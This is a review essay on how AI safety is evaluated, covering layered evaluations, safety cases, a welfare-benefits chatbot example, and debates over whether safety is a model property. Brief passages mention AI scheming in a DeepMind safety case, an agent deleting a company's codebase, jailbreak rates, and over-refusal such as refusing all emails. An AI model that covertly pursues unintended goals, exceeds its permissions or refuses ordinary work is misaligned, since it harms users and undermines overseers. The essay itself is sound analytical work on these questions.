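A false output does not necessarily mislead anyone. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a video of a cat scuba diving, which is false but fools nobody. A genuine photograph with the wrong caption, however, can mislead people. Evaluations at the human interaction layer therefore test whether people who see the material come to believe it. Researchers show participants real and synthetic items and ask which are true, or measure participants' opinions before and after they see the material. With a control group, the participants' answers support the claim that the material changed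 these people's beliefs under these conditions.

Experiments can also reveal that a safeguard causes harm. Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that when some items are labelled as fake, people may find the unlabelled ones more believable. A test of the labelling software would count every correct label as a success and miss this effect.

At the systemic layer, researchers study whether widespread use of AI makes public information worse or reduces trust in it. They can survey the same population over several years, or measure how much of what people read and watch is false. One study of fake news in the United States used nationally representative data on what people consumed on phones, computers and television, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest doing the same for synthetic content. Such data support the claim that public information changed as people adopted AI, but researchers need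 a comparison to claim that AI caused the change. One group compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, in places with more and less access to ChatGPT.

A good result at one layer doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. A model could become more accurate while more people believe its remaining errors. Trust in news could fall even if no single user is badly misled, because people begin to dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

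### How researchers study people and institutions

An experiment is the best way to find out whether an AI system caused an effect, because the researchers decide who uses the system. But experiments can be unrealistic, since participants know they are in a study, and many come from wealthy countries and have more education than the people who will use the product. The sample may also be too small to detect a rare harm. User testing is closer to real use. Researchers watch people try a particular product, often have them think aloud, and question them afterwards. The findings may not apply to other products, and companies have mostly used such testing to improve products and have seldom published the results.

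Interviews and workplace observation can uncover problems that nobody has thought to ask about. A researcher who sat at the clinic's reception for a week might learn that staff approve the drafts in one batch at the end of the day, which no log of the assistant's output would show. Weidinger and colleagues cite ethnographic research, which involves long observation of a group at work, that found an AI system amplified unfair discrimination after a police force adopted it. Such a study describes one place in detail, but its findings may not apply elsewhere, and the researcher's presence can disturb the work.

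Affected people can help design a test as well as take part in it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends asking communities whether a benchmark's scenarios match the harms they experience. If groups disagree about how harmful a scenario is, evaluators should report the disagreement rather than average the groups' judgments. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need a permanent role, and compares AI testing to medicine. In 1993, a US Food and Drug Administration guideline made studying sex differences a standing expectation in drug trials, which goodwill alone had not achieved. The note proposes regular funding for evaluation outside the West.

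Participation takes people's time, and a test that compares ethnic or sexual minorities requires someone to record who belongs to each group. Weidinger and colleagues warn that recording this may endanger the people the test is meant to protect, and that some communities may not want to be included at all.

In an impact assessment, an organisation asks before deployment whom the system could affect and how, or examines the effects afterwards. One assessment made after deployment found that low-skilled employees had more negative emotions after their workplace adopted AI, while high-skilled employees became more creative. An average across all staff could have hidden both effects. Organisations can also run a pilot in one department or hospital and compare it with others. Pilots can mislead when a benefit depends on few people having the technology. An AI tool that polishes job applications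 may help its first hundred users get interviews, but it gives nobody an advantage if every applicant has it.

After release, researchers can analyse records of use. Ibrahim and colleagues describe work that combined millions of ChatGPT conversation logs with repeated surveys of the same users about their emotional well-being. Logs capture what people do, including rare events that a laboratory would miss. But companies seldom share logs, reading them raises privacy concerns, and the logs rarely show whether the chatbot caused a user's distress or the user sought it out because of that distress. Complaints and reviews add reports of harm that the logs don't record, though only from people who noticed something was wrong. The patient with the confusing letter may never complain, because she may think she followed her doctor's advice.

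### How rare these studies were in 2023

To find out how often evaluators used such methods, Weidinger and colleagues gathered every safety evaluation of generative AI that their co-authors and reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They counted a publication if it reported results for a generative AI system and described either a set of inputs with a metric or the use of a method such as red teaming or a user study. They coded each evaluation by kind of output, area of harm and layer.

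Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a summary on Google DeepMind's website, that capability evaluations made up 85.6 per cent of the total, human interaction evaluations 9.1 per cent and systemic impact evaluations 5.3 per cent.

The imbalance is too large to be an accident of the sample, but the exact figures deserve caution. The reviewers collected what they already knew, and they knew AI research best. They counted only evaluations with results for generative AI, which excluded much of the older social research on AI, including the police study. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and a study of its effects on an institution takes longer than a benchmark. The count also gives a benchmark and a long ethnography the same weight, so it doesn't measure how much researchers learned from each.

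Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, corrected some of these problems. This team, which included most of the same researchers, searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, and invited submissions from other researchers. Their review covers more than 200 evaluations published from 2018 to 15 December 2023, and they again found few that examined human interaction or systemic impact. Such evaluations were more common for some risks, such as economic and environmental harm. Rauh and colleagues attribute the gap partly to habit, since AI developers know automated benchmarks well. They add that outsiders can easily send questions to a commercial model but can't inspect its training data or filters. Their search covered only publications in English, and it ended two months after the earlier one, so it can't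 show change over time.

Later reviews have sorted evaluations differently. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent test only for risks their designers defined in advance and 68 per cent use single exchanges with a model. Because the review covers only benchmarks, it can't show whether studies with users have become more common.

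*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) analysed 791 measures of ethical principles such as fairness and privacy, from 257 papers on AI of all kinds. Of these measures, 57.3 per cent assess the model, 42.6 per cent its output and 25.4 per cent the interaction between users and output, with some in more than one category. The share for interaction is larger than in the 2023 review, but most of the evidence is no newer, because the database search covered papers only up to August 2023. The share is probably larger because the principles include trust, which researchers usually measure by asking users about it.

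More recently, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly from outside researchers. It scored how much detail each gave on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a full account. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Developers had also begun to report less about bias and emissions. But the study deliberately left out effects on people and society, so its scores don't update the 5.3 per cent. That figure and the other two describe 2023, and none of these later reviews establishes the current shares.

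### The limits that its supporters accept

Weidinger and colleagues would keep capability tests, which they call critical but insufficient and treat as an early sign of possible harm. A developer can run these tests while training a model and change the model if the results are bad. Evidence of a system's effects on society arrives after release, when people may already depend on it. If a model can't produce convincing fake photographs, nobody needs to study whether its photographs fool newspaper editors. The sociotechnical objection is to relying on capability tests alone, and to claims that a model is safe regardless of how it is used.

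They also accept that no evaluation can cover every use of a system that people may put to almost any purpose. A developer can test the likely uses it imagines, but it will miss some, so somebody has to monitor the system after release and give people a way to report harm.

Social harms are especially hard to trace to a particular system. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of social media and eating disorders among teenagers, a link people suspected long before there was evidence for it. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, reports a similar argument from Rumman Chowdhury, a researcher who evaluates AI systems. She said AI evaluation is more complex than software testing because it is hard to identify the harms precisely and establish how they come about, which also makes them hard to prevent. A security team does not face this difficulty when it has seen a patient's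 record arrive at an outside address.

Tests of components also have an attribution problem. Rismani and colleagues found no case among their 791 measures in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. An improved fairness score for a hiring model, for instance, doesn't necessarily mean that employers treat applicants more fairly. This is a good reason to study the applicants, but attribution is difficult there too. Employers change their recruiters and job advertisements while they introduce AI, and applicants use AI to write their applications. To isolate the effect of one model, a researcher needs similar employers who don't use it, and these become harder to find as the technology spreads.

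## The safety-engineering view that combines both kinds of evidence

Safety engineers can use evidence both from attacking a system and from studying its users. They argue that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, and they look for the evidence that each step of the argument needs. For example, they might run a security test to check whether strangers can open a database, and watch nurses at work to check whether they notice an alarm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates safety engineering to around 1950, when engineers began to deal with the risks of space flight and some military technology.

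### From hazard to safety case

Safety engineers start with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, whether or not any part has failed. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump that delivers a drug at the wrong rate. To find the causes, engineers can draw a fault tree. They write the hazard at the top, then everything that could cause it, then the causes of those causes, down to basic faults such as a sticking valve. They join causes with "or" if any one of them is enough and with "and" if several must occur together. For instance, a nurse's typing error might lead to an overdose only if the pump also accepts a rate that no patient should receive.

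In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers start with one component, such as a sensor that measures the flow, list the ways it can fail, and trace each failure through the pump to the patient. A sensor that reads too low could make the pump speed up and overdose the patient. If nothing else would prevent this, the sensor is a single point of failure and the engineers add a control. This might be a second sensor, preferably of a different design, because two identical sensors can fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues see the same danger when developers use one AI model to check another. If both models learned from the same data, the checking model may miss the errors that the other tends to make.

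The engineers set all this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. They break the main claim into narrower claims that would together make it true, and support each with test results, studies or records. In many industries a regulator reads the safety case before approving the system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that engineers should start writing the safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until the system is retired.

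Some safety engineers doubt that fault trees and failure mode analysis suit AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that these methods come from hardware, where parts break at random and engineers can measure how often. Software fails because of flaws in its design, as the Therac-25's software did when an operator typed quickly. Machine learning adds another difficulty because designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf's objection applies to entering a failure rate for a language model in a fault tree, as an engineer might for a valve. But engineers can still use a tree without numbers to find causes that nobody has dealt with.

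Khlaaf prefers methods that examine the whole system. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to AI. Analysts map who or what controls each process and ask when an instruction, or the lack of one, would be dangerous. The paper found potential sources of harm in how organisations develop AI as well as in how the AI operates.

### Systems that work as intended

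Safety analysis traditionally focused on failures and assumed that a machine was safe if it did what its designers intended. According to McDermid and colleagues, engineers began to question this assumption more openly when machines became autonomous. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that must get into the correct lane for a turn. The car could do this perfectly by cutting in front of other drivers, so it needs a separate safety requirement, such as never crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

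Khlaaf criticises AI developers for assuming that a system is safe if it follows human intentions. Good intentions reduce some dangers, but someone still has to assess how the system could harm other people while carrying them out. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, harmed people while doing what officials had designed it to do.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues call the assessment of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety is the assessment of a general-purpose model before anyone has decided how it will be used. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for example, rely heavily on benchmarks and red teams to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

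The same humanoid robot would need different safeguards in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use and check its control software closely. In the factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance workers, so the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it on again from a safe distance. An engineer who tested the robot without knowing where it would work could not tell which of these safeguards it needed.

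Engineers sometimes try to certify a component before they know its use, and a car industry standard provides for this. One of the three researchers advised on such a case, a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer could fit one to every wheel, fit one to each front wheel and one to the rear axle, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. The effect of a motor cutting out depends on the arrangement, so the analysts had to consider every arrangement. McDermid and colleagues found this harder than analysing an actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

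Upstream tests can still help the people who analyse a particular use. If tests show that a model becomes unreliable when conditions differ from its training data, the engineers of a self-driving car trained in France can ask whether German road signs differ enough to matter. McDermid and colleagues think research is needed to find a systematic way of applying upstream results to particular uses. They also accept that some risks don't belong to any one application, and they would leave these to a national AI regulator. A shipping regulator, for example, can judge an AI system that plans voyages but has no authority over a model that people use to influence elections.

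The two kinds of assessment also differ in how much failure they tolerate. A traditional safety target might allow one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, whereas some published tests of models report jailbreaks that succeed in tens of per cent of attempts. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of a successful jailbreak, which the upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

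### Dobbe's objection to technical definitions of safety

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws a more radical conclusion from the same tradition. The paper responds to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. The survey defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as an interface or filters, and safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe would also count users, staff and working procedures as parts of the system, which makes his idea of a system close to that of a deployment. He argues that the narrower definitions draw attention to software fixes and away from others, such as training staff or banning a use.

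Following Leveson, Dobbe separates reliability from safety, because a system's safety does not depend only on how reliable its components are. More accurate facial recognition is more dangerous when used by someone who wants to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but planes fly safely because crews receive live measurements and are trained to handle sudden changes.

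Dobbe also objects to calling harm "unintended" just because the user did not mean to cause it. Once developers know that a model malfunctions in a certain way, they can foresee the harm, and he thinks they or the organisation deploying the model should prevent it. Lay users often cannot spot the fault.

Dobbe's most controversial argument is that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that many safety-critical settings should use simpler models or no AI. He builds on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limits, so developers can keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what it should do or must never do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case.

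Dobbe's argument about reliability is convincing, and the experts he criticises accept part of it. Their survey mentions system safety, and its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), says the impact of technical safeguards depends on the social and institutional context. His case for simpler models is weaker, because he doesn't compare the harm done by narrow and general systems. Robodebt did harm with very simple arithmetic. An organisation can also restrict a general model without replacing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of each use, and discusses limits on what AI agents can do. It cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, which the agent could not have done without permission to delete files.

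### A chatbot that advises on welfare benefits

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to advise residents on food benefits. The chatbot drafts answers to residents' typed questions, and a caseworker checks each draft before it goes out. One hazard is that an eligible family believes it doesn't qualify. The fault tree for this hazard has two main branches. In one, the chatbot drafts a wrong answer *and* the caseworker misses the mistake. In the other, the answer is correct but the family misunderstands it.

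If 10 per cent of drafts are wrong and caseworkers miss half of these, 5 per cent of answers go out wrong. But the city may have measured the caseworkers on mistakes of average difficulty. If the chatbot mostly gets hard questions wrong, and caseworkers miss 80 per cent of mistakes on those, the figure is 8 per cent. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people and chatbots struggle with the same questions. The study tested caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on SNAP, the American food benefit. Without a chatbot, the caseworkers answered 49 per cent of questions correctly, but only 38 per cent of a group that language models had answered wrongly.

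A safety case for the city's chatbot would need at least these six claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Attack tests | Benchmarks | User studies | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private data leaks | Main evidence | Little use | Show what residents disclose | Can detect leaks, but only afterwards |
| The advice is correct | Show whether hostile text can change it | Main evidence | Supply realistic questions | Checks samples of real answers |
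| Applicants understand the advice | No | Measure reading level only | Main evidence | Repeated questions and badly completed forms give clues |
| Staff catch errors | No | No | Main evidence, using planted errors | Shows whether checking remains careful |
| The advice is as good in other languages | No | Compare accuracy | Compare understanding | Compares complaints and outcomes |
| The city finds and corrects harm after release | Test the response to a break-in | No | Rehearse the handling of complaints | Main evidence |

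To test the first claim, testers could plant an invented applicant's record and try to extract it, as the clinic's red team did. If the chatbot can't open case files at all, the city has a better argument than a failed attack would provide, though the city must still protect whatever residents type into the chat.

The city could begin testing the advice with Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which contains 459 SNAP question scenarios and criteria for good answers that policy experts have validated. The chatbot's score may depend on how the questions are written. Gosciak and colleagues tried 89 questions on a real chatbot built for caseworkers, which scored 85 per cent when it could choose from a list of answers and 76 per cent when it had to write its own. Their questions state the client's age and whether the client is disabled, details that a resident may not think to mention. An elderly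 or disabled applicant can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, for instance, but most other adults can't. If the city asks for short answers, the chatbot may give the general rule and leave out the exception even when it is working as intended.

Researchers could test whether applicants understand the advice by asking them to read an answer and then complete the form. The test would need to include people who find official letters difficult.

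The city needs evidence like Gosciak and colleagues' experiment to evaluate the claim that staff catch errors. They gave 94 caseworkers suggestions from a simulated chatbot, some deliberately wrong, while 31 others worked without suggestions. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Correct suggestions raised accuracy on hard questions from 22 to 68 per cent. The results support using a chatbot, but they give the city little reason to assume that caseworkers will catch its mistakes.

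The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so staff with access to the rules might do better, at least when they have time. Only monitoring can show what happens over months. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles in which caseworkers tended to use their chatbot less over time. If the city's staff similarly lose interest in checking drafts, a short experiment will not reveal it.

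Language is a problem even before anyone measures the quality of the advice. Researchers at Rutgers reviewed 56 American SNAP websites and found that 11 had chatbots, four of which supported Spanish. General-purpose models may also answer in languages nobody planned for. Guarino, in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*, recalls a small pilot in which a user switched to Haitian Creole and the model continued in it. This may well have helped the user, whom a narrower system might have turned away. But if the city has tested only English and Spanish, its safety case does not cover that conversation, and the caseworker may be unable to read the draft.

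The last claim requires somebody to trace a mistake to everyone who received the same advice, not only the person who complained. New York City used weaker remedies for its business chatbot. After journalists found that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law, the city added disclaimers, including one telling users to "always double-check" the answers (The City, 2024). The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported that the city also improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take, before taking it down in February 2026. In a safety case, a disclaimer counts as a control only if there is evidence that users act on it.

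The overall argument needs all six claims, so no benchmark score can make up for chatbot advice that applicants misunderstand.

### Arguing for a decision already made

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the official inquiry as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people who produced the case widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years.

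In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts his inquiry's finding that the military had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and few of them knew it existed. When officials signed it off during a slide presentation, 40 per cent of the risks remained open or without proper controls, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety". He still considers safety cases invaluable, but wants the people who operate and maintain a system to help write them. He also thinks a safety case should be an argument that the system's risks are under control, rather than that the system is safe.

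Feakins and colleagues warn that AI developers could make the same mistake. In much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI, researchers start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers test their engines too, but they base their confidence on decisions made throughout design and manufacture.

In one such safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found serious gaps in this argument, including that DeepMind had not defined severe harm or made clear whether the "model" included tools and memory. DeepMind had limited the argument to internal use without saying whether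 this meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also assumed that an AI under ordinary oversight would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm, but the reviewers pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. They judged that the test results only weakly supported the claim about the model in use.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research, so the review doesn't prove that the company was rationalising a decision. They could criticise the safety case only because DeepMind had published it. But they found these problems by trying to show that the system was unsafe, which its developers have less incentive to do. McDermid and colleagues suggest making this routine by having a red team write an opposing "risk case" for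 the regulator to read. Feakins and colleagues are more sceptical, and note that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes questioning decision-makers as another safeguard. They would have to say which claims in the safety case their decision depends on, and to imagine that the decision had proved unsafe six months later and explain what they might have misjudged. Such checks matter because AI companies' safety frameworks commonly call for a safety case or an analysis of the remaining risk, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outside assessments of whether companies follow these frameworks are still limited.

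### Too many uses to list

A safety case must state what a system will be used for, but people use general-purpose models for almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 identifies this breadth as an obstacle to assuring safety. Khlaaf agrees that nobody can assess a model for every conceivable task, and thinks trying to do so is a mistake. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. She proposes that each organisation define an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where approval for motorways in clear weather does not extend to city streets in a storm. The benefits chatbot's domain might be questions about food benefits from adult residents in English or Spanish, with a caseworker handling everything else.

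Developers can do part of the safety work without knowing every way a system will be used. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can list all possible harms and proposes looking for bottlenecks, the steps that many harmful uses depend on. A developer who finds one can put a control there.

The organisation that deploys the system has to do the rest of the work, and there is a lot of it. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months just to review one safety case that someone else had written. A city welfare office has less expertise and can't inspect the model's training, and the next update may invalidate its tests. McDermid and colleagues propose dividing the safety case into modules, so that the developer's part covers the model's general safeguards and the city's part covers its staff, procedures and applicants. Each city would then not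 have to repeat the developer's tests. But this brings back the problem of the electric motor, because the developer has to make assumptions about how people will use the model, and someone at the city has to check that they hold there.

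## Is safety a property of the model or of its use

Companies red-team their models before releasing them, and lawmakers have looked for an amount of training computation above which a model is dangerous enough to regulate. Both practices assume that a model can be safe or unsafe by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) dispute this in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask whether an AI is safe without specifying a context of use.

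### The phishing email

Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot to write an email to an employee about an urgent project deadline, telling her to open the attached file. A real colleague might send the same email. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker never shows it to the model. Honest users make the same request, so the developer could reliably prevent this misuse only by making the model refuse to write emails at all.

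Better training can't solve this problem, because the request doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the attacker from the colleague. The attacker also doesn't need a jailbreak, so a developer that had fixed every known jailbreak would still have a model that writes good phishing emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Someone who wants to spread disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask questions that any biologist might ask. Their argument about biological weapons also relied on their judgment that, with the technology of 2024, the laboratory work was the hard part and the information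 was already online. A model that could coach a novice through the laboratory work would weaken that part of the argument.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and it presents its argument as weaker for accidents, bias and prompt injection. It accepts that studying models makes sense when the concern is people relying on bad medical or legal advice. Even for misuse, it allows exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them, and a model can be at fault for reproducing copyrighted text it has memorised.

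They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured consented. They still think a developer can reasonably block all nude images, because society loses less from this than from blocking all emails.

Whether a safeguard in the model is worthwhile depends on how many honest people make the same request and how much harm an attacker could do with the answer. If one in 10,000 requests for a workplace email comes from a phisher, refusing them all turns away 9,999 honest users to stop one attacker, who could have written the email himself. If one in ten requests for help making a nerve agent came from an attacker, refusing them all would disappoint nine curious people and might prevent a massacre. The model lacks the context to identify the attacker in both cases, but refusal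 is unreasonable only in the first.

The argument also fits a chatbot better than an agent. An agent that writes the email, builds a fake login page and collects the passwords sees most of the context the chatbot lacked, and its developer can train it to stop. An attacker can respond by dividing the work among models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which adversaries combined pairs of individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither model could reliably complete alone.

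Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that runs a model can also review an account's past activity, which is easier than judging one request at a time because there may be hundreds of requests to go on.

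They would keep red teaming but change its purpose. They think it is pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Red teams should instead give early warning of new things attackers can do. If AI could carry out a whole attack, from studying a victim's social media to taking over an account and hiding the traces, defenders would need to know before criminals tried it.

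### Safeguards that belong in the model

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe objected to the essay's title. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, O'Keefe (2024) argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the deployment. He adds that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor admit exceptions and say that training models to refuse is not useless. They are also partly answering different questions. O'Keefe asks where to put a safeguard, while Narayanan and Kapoor also ask where to judge safety. For example, the manufacturer of a syringe pump can build in a maximum rate, which may be the best safeguard available, but the hospital still has to find out how nurses use the pump.

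O'Keefe's point is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so only the safeguards built into the model remain, and further training can remove even those. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, since a user would then have to find that material and train the model on it.

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Alignment, which means getting an AI to act as people intend, often depends on context and preferences. Capability control sets hard limits that should hold even when someone is trying to bypass them. Developers can impose these limits by changing the training data, changing the weights, or controlling a finished system's inputs, outputs and actions. The paper recommends combining all of these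 methods because each fails in a different way. It also lists as unsolved the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described, that some knowledge has both good and bad uses. For example, much of the biology that would help an attacker also helps a doctor.

### Behaviour as a function of model, scaffolding and context

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make the case against testing only the model in a more formal way. They write the behaviour of an AI in use as

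B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around it (its instructions, memory, search, interface and tools) and C is the context, including the users, their task and any oversight. M and S together make up the system, and adding C gives the deployment.

They describe two hypothetical clinics that use the same model. Clinic A passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer, so someone who asks about a drug interaction gets an immediate reply. Clinic B adds scaffolding that makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything.

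Any test of the model alone gives a result T(M), which is the same for both clinics because they use the same M. But their assistants behave differently, so f(M, S_A, C) does not equal f(M, S_B, C). Therefore, no rule that uses only T(M) can predict both behaviours correctly.

The argument is valid, and one such pair of clinics is enough to prove it, but one pair doesn't show how much behaviour varies across deployments. If most deployments of a model behaved almost alike, T(M) would be a good estimate for nearly all of them. Different behaviour also doesn't always mean different safety. The paper illustrates its scaffolds with a patient who takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and asks GPT-4o whether a potassium supplement is safe. With a clarifying scaffold, the model asks about dose, kidney disease and blood tests. Even without the scaffold, it warns the patient not to start the supplement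 until a doctor has confirmed the need and the dose.

Tests of a model can also set bounds on harm. If a model never produces a working recipe for a toxin when tested with many different instructions and tools, testers have evidence that it won't do so in similar deployments, even though they can't predict exactly how it will behave in a given one. In terms of the formula, if f(M, S, C) stays below some level of harm for every S and C in a set, that level is an upper bound for every deployment in the set.

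An upper bound on a model's capabilities is reliable only if the tested configurations cover the ways the model will be used. A model that cannot answer questions about drug interactions on its own can look them up once it is connected to a pharmacy database, so testing it without tools would set the bound too low. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had this weakness because it did not make clear whether "the model" included tools and memory.

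The formula poses just as much of a problem for people who study deployments. A careful field study of Clinic B describes one combination of M, S and C. If the developer replaces the model the following month, M changes, and the study no longer establishes how the clinic's assistant behaves. Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to limit every claim to the combination they tested, so that "this model is aligned" would become a statement about how a model scored with a particular scaffold in a particular context.

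### What benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and SafetyBench, to see which parts of behaviour existing tests cover. Two trained coders from outside the team rated each benchmark on eight dimensions, giving 0 for a dimension the benchmark ignored, 1 for one it partly covered and 2 for one it explicitly measured. The dimensions included whether a model clarifies vague requests, whether users can steer how it works, and whether it helps them check its answer. The coders agreed on 120 of 128 ratings, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

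None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether a model helps users check an answer. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that serve customers under a company's rules, gave any credit for letting users steer the process, and it received a 1.

The problem remained in benchmarks that used real conversations. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million logs of people talking to chatbots but scores only one response to each task. Chatbot Arena, where people talk to chatbots and vote for the better one, received some credit on four dimensions. Arena-Hard, which reuses selected Arena prompts, received credit on one.

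The audit is good evidence about these benchmarks but weaker evidence about AI evaluation as a whole. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the benchmarks and drew the dimensions from research on how people interact with computers, and they accept that other dimensions would have produced a different audit. Several of the benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning and were never presented as measures of safety. The audit also left out experiments with users, such as the Los Angeles study of whether caseworkers catch a chatbot's mistakes. Finally, a missing measurement matters only if what it would measure varies between deployments.

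### The same model in different scaffolds

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. They gave each model 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. The first set made the model a plain chatbot. The second told it to clarify the request first, the third to propose a plan and wait for approval, and the fourth to help the user check the answer by stating its assumptions and uncertainty. The coders did not know which instructions had produced each transcript. The table gives the average score, from 0 to 2, for how well the model helped the user check the answer. It covers only the 12 questions that left out something important.

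| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The instructions to help the user raised Claude's score to the maximum and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot, though the differences between its scores could be due to chance. A developer therefore can't test a scaffold on one model and assume it will have the same effect on another.

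The experiment is small, with 12 answers behind each figure, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Claude's perfect score is also unsurprising, because the coders were largely measuring whether a model followed its instructions. The scores conflict with the paper's proposed rule that evidence from a simpler setting gives an upper bound for a more complete one. Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot, and better instructions raised its score to 2.00.

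In a much larger experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that scaffolding often makes little difference on average. The study tested six models from February 2026 on four benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and methods in advance.

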